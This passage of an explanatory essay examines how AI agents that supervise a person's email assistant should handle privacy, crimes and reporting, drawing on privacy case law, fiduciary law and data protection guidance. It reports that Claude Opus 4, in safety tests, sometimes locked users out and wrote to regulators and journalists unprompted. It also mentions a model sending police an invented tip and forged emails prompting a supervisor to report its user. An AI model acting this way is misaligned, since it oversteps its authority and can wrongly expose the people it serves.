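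When American authorities ask for a user's records, OpenAI (2026) requires a warrant or its equivalent for what the user wrote, except in an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety. A subpoena can be enough for other data about the user. OpenAI tells the user before it discloses anything in response to a demand, unless the law forbids this or there are exceptional circumstances.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 75 government requests for content in the second half of 2025, and OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of them. In the first half of 2026 it received 146 such requests, nearly twice as many, though still very few for a service of that size. These figures don't seem to include the cases that OpenAI refers to the police on its own initiative.

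If Ana keeps her supervisor agent's records on her own computer, someone who wants them generally has to demand them from her, so she finds out and can object. If a company keeps them, she may learn about the demand only afterwards.

### When the model itself reports the user

So far, people have made the final decision to inform on a user. In safety tests, however, Claude Opus 4 sometimes made that decision alone, according to the system card Anthropic published in May 2025 to report on the model's behaviour. When testers gave the model evidence of serious wrongdoing in invented situations, tools such as email, and instructions to act boldly, it sometimes locked users out of their systems or wrote to journalists and law enforcement. In one test, it emailed American regulators about faked results from a drug trial. Anthropic warned that such actions could go wrong if the model had incomplete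 or misleading information.

Anthropic has tested later models for the same behavior. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should think and act. In it, Anthropic asks the model to rule out unauthorized whistleblowing for now. Anthropic thinks such whistleblowing could be right in principle, but that the model's judgment isn't good enough yet and that mistakes would do serious harm.

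This rule makes sense for a supervisor too. The model that sent Philadelphia's police an invented tip about a homicide wasn't even trying to expose anyone. Attackers could also exploit a supervisor that could report crimes. Someone who wanted to hurt Ana could email her a forged invoice and a few lines about hiding money, and her supervisor might then report her.

### If Ana breaks the law

Suppose Ana did some freelance work and tells her assistant to leave a €6,000 invoice out of the papers for her tax adviser. The supervisor's task was to catch the assistant's mistakes, but the assistant is doing exactly what she asked. There are four main answers to what the supervisor should do:

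| Answer | What the supervisor does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | Checks only that the papers go to the right Marta | The same rule would ignore a planned shooting |
| Refuse | Holds the email and tells Ana why | Ana can send the papers herself, and she may have done nothing wrong |
| Tell the provider | Sends a flag to the company, whose staff decide what to do | Strangers may read her papers because of a mistake |
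| Tell the authorities | Writes to the tax office | An error or a forged email could start an investigation |

The invoice may have an innocent explanation. Perhaps the client never paid, or Ana has already given Marta a copy. A supervisor that sees only one mailbox can't check this, but Ana can easily explain. For something like this, the supervisor should at most ask her or refuse to help.

A threat to someone's life is different, because a refusal may not prevent the harm and asking the user may only warn them. The third answer is the most defensible in this case, provided the threshold is high and a person makes the decision. The user should know about the exception in advance. Human therapists have mandatory reporting rules, which a patient can look up before saying anything. Axios noted when OpenAI launched its parental controls that these rules didn't bind ChatGPT.

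A designer can enforce much of this by limiting what the supervisor can see and do, instead of trusting its judgment. A supervisor that can send messages only to Ana can't write to the tax office, whatever it concludes. If the program that checks her attachments can report only "payslip", "invoice" or "medical letter", nobody can use its reports to go through her finances. The program would also miss signs of a planned attack in her mail, but few people would accept having all their letters searched for crimes in order to catch a misaddressed payslip.

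The provider can still check requests to its own model for serious danger, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do, without having Ana's supervisor search her mailbox. If the company insists on a signal from the supervisor, that signal could mean only "possible danger to life", and a person could review it before anyone calls the police.

Sometimes the wrongdoer is a third party. A former partner might threaten Ana by email, and her assistant might file the message under "personal" and leave it out of her morning summary. A supervisor that notices this should show Ana the message and tell her how to reach the police. She should decide whether to call them, unless she is in immediate danger and can't respond. She knows the man and may have good reasons to go to a friend's house first.

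## Legal rules for people who watch another person's mail or agent

For now, companies largely decide whether a supervising agent leaves such choices to Ana. The law gives people who look after someone else's mail or affairs less freedom. Courts and legislators have worked out what an employer may read, when someone with a power of attorney may open private messages, and whom a human agent must tell about another agent's misconduct. They didn't write these rules for software, but the rules address the same questions about what a supervisor may see and do.

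### An employer that read private messages

Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer in Bucharest, set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers' questions. The company's rules banned personal use of its computers. In July 2007, the company recorded his messages for about a week. When he denied using the account privately, it produced a 45-page transcript that included messages to his brother and his fiancée. It then dismissed him, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

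In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and correspondence. A smaller panel of the Court had found no violation in 2016. The Grand Chamber, which hears the Court's most important cases, made the 2017 decision by eleven votes to six, according to SCL's *Employee Monitoring* (2017).

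The Convention binds states, not companies, so the violation was Romania's. Its courts had failed to balance the employee's privacy fairly against the company's interests. ASIL, a society of international lawyers, notes that employees knew private use was banned. But the Romanian courts hadn't established whether Bărbulescu had received notice of the monitoring itself.

The Grand Chamber listed the questions that national courts should ask in such cases. Suppose the bank where Ana works gives her an assistant for her work email and has a supervising agent watch it. One lunchtime, she uses the assistant to send her payslip to her tax adviser, Marta Keller. If she later took the bank to court, the questions might work out like this:

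| Question | Answer that helps the bank | Answer that helps Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Did the bank tell her beforehand? | A notice explained that the supervisor may open attachments | The staff handbook mentioned "monitoring" |
| How much does the supervisor read, for how long, and who sees the results? | Recipients and times, plus the text of flagged emails, which one reviewer may see | Every email, indefinitely, with reports to her manager |
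| Why does the bank monitor? | Assistants had sent customers' data to the wrong people | It likes to know what its staff are doing |
| Would something less intrusive work? | It tried checking only addresses, and leaks continued | It never tried |
| What happens to her? | The supervisor holds the email and asks her about it | The bank dismisses her |
| What safeguards does she have? | She can see the flag and challenge it | She learns of the monitoring at a disciplinary meeting |

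Part of the second question is whether the employer monitors only the flow of messages, meaning who wrote to whom and when, or also reads their content, which needs a stronger justification. Liberties, a civil liberties organization, says that a general warning in a company's rules may not be enough notice, and that employers must consider in each case whether they could achieve their aim without reading the full content.

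A bank probably couldn't justify reading Ana's email just by pointing out that a program read it and no person did. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), a case about bulk interception by intelligence agencies, the European Court of Human Rights held that collecting and automatically searching messages already interferes with privacy, though less seriously than when an analyst examines them. If courts applied this reasoning to employers, they would need a justification for having a supervising agent read mail, though it could be weaker than the one needed for a manager to read the same mail.

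The extent of monitoring also matters more when software does it. Bărbulescu's employer had to find someone to read 45 pages. An AI agent could read every message that ten thousand employees send, so cost is no longer much of a limit on monitoring.

The test is less useful if Ana installs a supervisor for her own assistant at home. She knows about the monitoring because she set it up, and she can switch it off. A designer should still ask whether something less intrusive would work, but a court is unlikely to enforce this because Ana is both the person monitoring and the person being monitored.

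The court also said little about Bărbulescu's brother and fiancée. Neither had brought a case, but the company had read their messages too, and they had never agreed to its rules.

### Catalogue and content

An American can sign a power of attorney to let someone else act for them, for instance if they become ill. The law calls the signer the principal and the other person the agent. The Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* (2015) is a model law on when a company such as Google must show the agent the principal's email. Most states have adopted it in some form.

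Under the Act, a catalogue of communications lists the people the principal has exchanged messages with, their electronic addresses, and the date and time of each message. An agent with general authority can get the catalogue unless the principal, the power of attorney or a court rules it out. To get the content of the messages, the agent needs a power of attorney that expressly grants authority over that content.

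For the payslip email, the catalogue would show that Ana wrote to Marta Keller's address at 14:02 on 3 November. Gmail's metadata scope would also show the subject line.

The Uniform Law Commission's *RUFADAA vs. UFADAA* explains that under the 2014 version of the act, anyone entitled to read the principal's paper mail could also read the email unless the principal had prohibited it. Technology firms and privacy advocates fought that version in the state legislatures, arguing that email is different from paper mail, and the drafters reversed the default.

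Designers of supervising agents could borrow this default. A supervisor would start with the catalogue and get content only if the user expressly allowed it, in a choice that should be separate from accepting the terms of service. Under the Act, a user's direction about disclosure overrides a conflicting clause in the terms, unless the user had to agree to that clause by a distinct act. The permissions that Muse's users gave during setup are weaker evidence of what they want than a separate choice would be.

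Several of the Act's smaller rules would also suit software:

- A company doesn't have to disclose email that the user has deleted, even if it could recover it, because the drafters took deletion as a sign that the user didn't want anyone to see it. A supervisor's log may keep a copy of an email long after Ana has deleted the original, so deleting the email should delete the copy too.
- A company can give the agent partial access, limited to what the agent's task requires.
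- An agent may not use its authority to impersonate the user. If a supervisor with permission to send mail corrects a mistake, its message should therefore make clear that Ana didn't write it.

A company can refuse a request limited to "any email pertaining to financial matters" if sorting the mailbox would be too burdensome. A court may then order it to disclose everything, nothing, or the messages from certain dates. A language model can now do this sorting at little expense, so a company would find it harder to argue that it must disclose all or nothing. The model still has to read the whole mailbox to find the financial emails, but it doesn't have to pass on the rest.

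The phone study showed that the line between catalogue and content is a crude measure of privacy. The Act also sets no standard limit on the period a catalogue covers, so one could list everyone Ana has written to since she opened the account. A supervisor that checks one address needs far less than that. Where a document is stored can also matter more than how sensitive it is. A payslip attached to an email is content, but the same payslip in an online folder may count as an ordinary digital asset, which an agent with general authority can access by default.

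The Act covers people and organizations that hold a legal office, such as agent or trustee, so it doesn't decide what Ana's AI supervisor may read. An agent must certify under penalty of perjury that the power of attorney is in effect. While Ana can manage her own affairs, she can give the supervisor access herself by pressing "allow". The Act also excludes mail systems that an employer runs for its business, so it wouldn't help anyone get into her work account at the bank.

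### Whom an agent must tell

The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law from 2006, deals mainly with an agent's authority and duties. An agent normally has to keep a record of receipts, payments and other transactions. It doesn't have to show the record to anyone unless a court orders it to or someone on a short list asks. The list consists of:

- the principal
- a guardian or another person legally appointed to act for the principal
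- a government agency that protects the principal's welfare
- after the principal's death, whoever handles the estate

The drafters kept the list short to protect the principal's financial privacy. A worried daughter isn't on it, but she can ask a court to review the agent's conduct. The principal can then have her request dismissed, unless the court finds that the principal is no longer capable of revoking the agent's authority.

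These rules fit a supervisor's log well. The log should exist, and Ana should be able to read it whenever she likes, but her employer and relatives shouldn't have access just because they are curious or concerned. A human agent has 30 days to produce the record, and another 30 after explaining the delay in writing. That deadline doesn't carry over, because a program could produce the record in seconds.

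Under the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023), a power of attorney can't remove the duty to keep records, whereas the model act lets a principal waive it. The duty covers transactions, not everything the agent read, so it conflicts less than it may seem to with the privacy argument for supervisors that keep nothing. A log that recorded "sent one attachment to Marta Keller, 3 November" would serve much the same purpose without including Ana's salary.

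A principal can also appoint two agents at once, called coagents. By default, neither has to monitor the other. But if one actually knows that the other is breaching its duties, or is about to, it must tell the principal. If the principal is incapacitated, the agent must take reasonable steps to protect her. An agent that fails to do this is liable for the foreseeable damage it could have prevented.

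Unlike a coagent, a supervising agent has monitoring as its whole job, but it makes sense for both to tell Ana first and act without her only if she can't respond. The rule about imminent breaches matters most for email, since a warning before the payslip is sent is much more useful than one afterwards.

The legal meaning of incapacity is too narrow for software. It covers people who can't manage their affairs and people who are missing or detained, but not Ana when she is asleep and her assistant starts emptying her inbox. A supervisor should be able to pause the assistant then, because she can undo the pause when she wakes. For a step she can't undo, such as writing to everyone in her address book, the stricter legal rule for people is a better guide.

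The drafters also advise against appointing coagents in most cases, because the principal has to monitor two people, who may do contradictory things with her property. A supervisor that can stop the assistant but can't do the assistant's job avoids such contradictions.

An agent's authority is easier to end in software than in law. A power of attorney doesn't lapse merely because years have passed. Even after the principal revokes it, an agent who doesn't know this and acts in good faith can still bind her. An access token can expire after ten minutes, and a mail service can refuse a revoked token even if the assistant doesn't know it was revoked.

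### Who appointed the supervisor

Much of the remaining law on agents comes from court decisions. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, published by the American Law Institute in 2006, summarizes them. American judges often follow it, though it isn't legislation. Its commentary treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, so Ana's supervisor can't be her agent in the legal sense, but the company that runs the supervisor could be.

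What that company would owe Ana depends heavily on who appointed it and for what purpose. The nearest human equivalents are:

| Who sets up the supervisor | Nearest human role | Whom it must be loyal to |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, using a separate company | A second agent of Ana's | Ana |
| The assistant's provider, to help it serve Ana | A subagent | Ana and the provider |
| The assistant's provider, to enforce its own rules | The provider's own inspector | The provider |
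| Ana's employer | The employer's own inspector | The employer |

A subagent is someone an agent appoints to do part of the work the agent has agreed to do for the principal. The agent needs authority to make the appointment and is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. If the comparison holds, a provider would be responsible if its supervisor let Ana's payslip go to the wrong Marta. That is hard to reconcile with terms of service like Meta's, which hold users responsible for what the AI agent does.

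An agent may not use or pass on the principal's confidential information for its own purposes or anyone else's. A supervisor in either of the first two rows would therefore need Ana's agreement to use her payslip to train a model or choose adverts. However, the commentary allows, but does not require, an agent to tell the police about a crime that the principal is committing or about to commit. This exception assumes a human agent who can judge what they have seen better than a program can.

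An agent must also make a reasonable effort to tell the principal about facts that matter to its work for her. Suppose a supervisor discovers that Ana's assistant has been attaching medical letters to ordinary emails for a month. Ana would want to know at once, but the provider might prefer to fix the fault quietly. A supervisor that works for Ana should tell her. One that works only for the provider has no such duty under agency law, even if it runs the same model and reads the same emails. Other laws may still require the provider to inform her.

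The appointment also affects what the law treats a company as knowing. Under the rule of imputed knowledge, a principal generally counts as knowing any fact its agent knows that is material to the agent's duties. Suppose Ana's provider runs a supervisor for its own purposes, and the supervisor reads a threat against her from a former partner. If he later attacked her, she might argue that the provider knew about the threat and did nothing, as British Columbia argues about OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

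Whether the law treats the provider as knowing about the threat would depend partly on the supervisor's task. The threat was clearly material if the supervisor was meant to look for danger to life, but not if it only compared addresses with Ana's contacts. The rule also makes an exception when the agent has a duty to someone else not to tell its principal a fact. If the supervisor owed Ana confidentiality, the provider might therefore not be treated as knowing what the supervisor read. Without such a duty, a company that gives its supervisor a broad task and lets it see everything may become responsible for a lot of information that none of its employees has seen.

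It is unclear how courts would apply a rule about knowledge to a language model. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a dispute over trades made by computer, Singapore's highest court looked at what the programmer had known, because the program could only do what he had written it to do. That approach wouldn't work well for a language model, because nobody at a company writes down in advance how it will interpret a particular email. A court might instead look at the supervisor's flags, or at whether a person had opened them.

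### The people who write to Ana

Under American federal law, an email company may disclose the content of a stored message if either the sender or a recipient lawfully consents, according to the comments to the digital assets act. Ana's consent is therefore enough for the company to disclose emails her sister sent her. Some states, including California, have stricter rules about intercepting messages in transit.

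In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives the sister rights of her own. It protects information about any identifiable person, so an email about her divorce is her personal data even though it is in Ana's mailbox. She can ask an organization covered by the law what information it holds about her, and in some cases she can object to its use of that information or have the information deleted.

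She probably can't use these rights against Ana. The GDPR doesn't apply to what individuals do purely for personal or household reasons, and its preamble gives private correspondence as an example. If Ana runs a supervisor on her own laptop to check her own mail, she should be exempt. But the exemption is narrow. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice held that it didn't cover a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. It probably doesn't cover Ana's freelance work either, so the client with the €6,000 invoice may have rights against Ana that her sister lacks.

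The exemption doesn't cover companies that provide the tools, so the GDPR applies to a provider that runs the supervisor in its cloud. The provider's duties depend on whether it is a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, or a processor, which uses the data only on a controller's behalf. When Ana's bank hires a firm to supervise its staff's assistants, the bank is normally the controller and the firm a processor. But if the firm keeps flagged emails to enforce its own rules, it becomes a controller for that use because it chose the purpose.

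The roles are harder to assign at home, because a supervisor that checks Ana's mail on her instructions looks like a processor, but Ana herself is exempt. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, doesn't settle this. It expressly excludes domestic use of agents, adding only that such use may also have legal implications.

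The AEPD's advice to organizations is still useful for a home supervisor. The GDPR's principle of data minimisation limits personal data to what a purpose requires, and the AEPD applies this to each step of a task. When an agent answers an email, it needs the recipient's name to send the reply but not to check the grammar, and it doesn't need to analyze the text when sending. Each of a supervisor's checks can likewise be limited to the data it needs.

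In another of the AEPD's examples, an agent needs to find out whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. It could download the whole list, but it could also ask the organizer about that one person. Similarly, a small program that checks an address against Ana's contacts lets her supervisor find out whether that address is there without seeing the whole list.

The AEPD recommends that components shared by several activities keep minimal logs, which would record where a request came from and its type, but not its content. It warns that logs can contain data about people who should never have been part of the activity, such as Ana's sister if the assistant opens her email while looking for a payslip.

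When agents bring in new recipients of personal data, the AEPD expects organizations to tell both the users and the people whose data they process. Taken literally, this would require a provider to collect the address of everyone who writes to Ana so that it could contact them. The GDPR has an exception for notices that would take disproportionate effort, and providers would presumably rely on it. A request from the sister for her data would cause a similar problem, since the provider would have to search Ana's mailbox to answer it, though it would not have to search the supervisor's records if the supervisor had kept none.

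Sensitive information is a more serious obstacle. The AEPD accepts that an organization's legitimate interests can often justify security checks that are necessary and proportionate. For information about health, religion or sexual orientation, among other things, the GDPR also requires a specific exception, such as explicit consent. Ana can give that consent for her own doctor's letter, but not for information about her sister's miscarriage.

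Limiting the supervisor to metadata might not avoid this either. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that information can count as sensitive even if it reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly, as a sender's address at a fertility clinic might. Mail services have scanned messages for spam and viruses for decades without asking each sender, which suggests that regulators will tolerate some automated reading. It is unclear whether they would also tolerate a language model that interprets every email.

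### What regulators have said about supervising agents

The AEPD favors automated supervision. It reasons that when an organization automates its work with personal data, it should automate the checks at least as much. The measures it lists include agents that monitor other agents, and circuit breakers that stop an agent when it suddenly starts reading or sending large amounts of data. The circuit breakers are much the same idea as the count rule for Summer Yue's inbox.

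It doesn't accept an AI supervisor as a replacement for a person, though. Under its guidance, an organization shouldn't let an agent answer email automatically if the agent also reads messages that could contain an attack and has unrestricted access to sensitive information. The agent can handle untrusted mail and sensitive data together only if a person supervises its actions. That person needs the authority to change the outcome and enough information and time for each decision, so someone who approves prompts out of habit would hardly meet the standard.

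Britain has kept its own version of the GDPR. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published "early thoughts" on AI agents in January 2026. The ICO worries that organizations will define an agent's purpose too broadly so that it can take on open-ended tasks. A supervisor's purpose would be too broad in this way if it were defined as "catch whatever the assistant gets wrong". The ICO also worries about how much personal information accumulates in personal assistants, and a supervisor with a full view would double that amount.

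techUK's *New ICO Tech Futures report on agentic AI opportunities and considerations* points out that responsibility becomes harder to assign when several companies supply parts of one system. Google might host Ana's mail, a second company might run her assistant, and a third might run the supervising agent on a model rented from a fourth. If her payslip leaked, each company could plausibly blame another.

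The ICO is preparing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which may clarify some of this. The ICO hasn't settled how much a supervisor should read. Its *Innovation opportunities* lists valuable subjects for research, including how much and what types of personal information are needed to govern agents, how to govern them while protecting privacy, and how to put things right when they fail.

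No court appears to have ruled yet on an AI agent that supervises a personal assistant agent. The first case may well come from a workplace, because an employee who lost her job over something a supervising agent found in her mail could rely on *Bărbulescu*, while a sister who objected to an agent reading her letters would have much less law to rely on.
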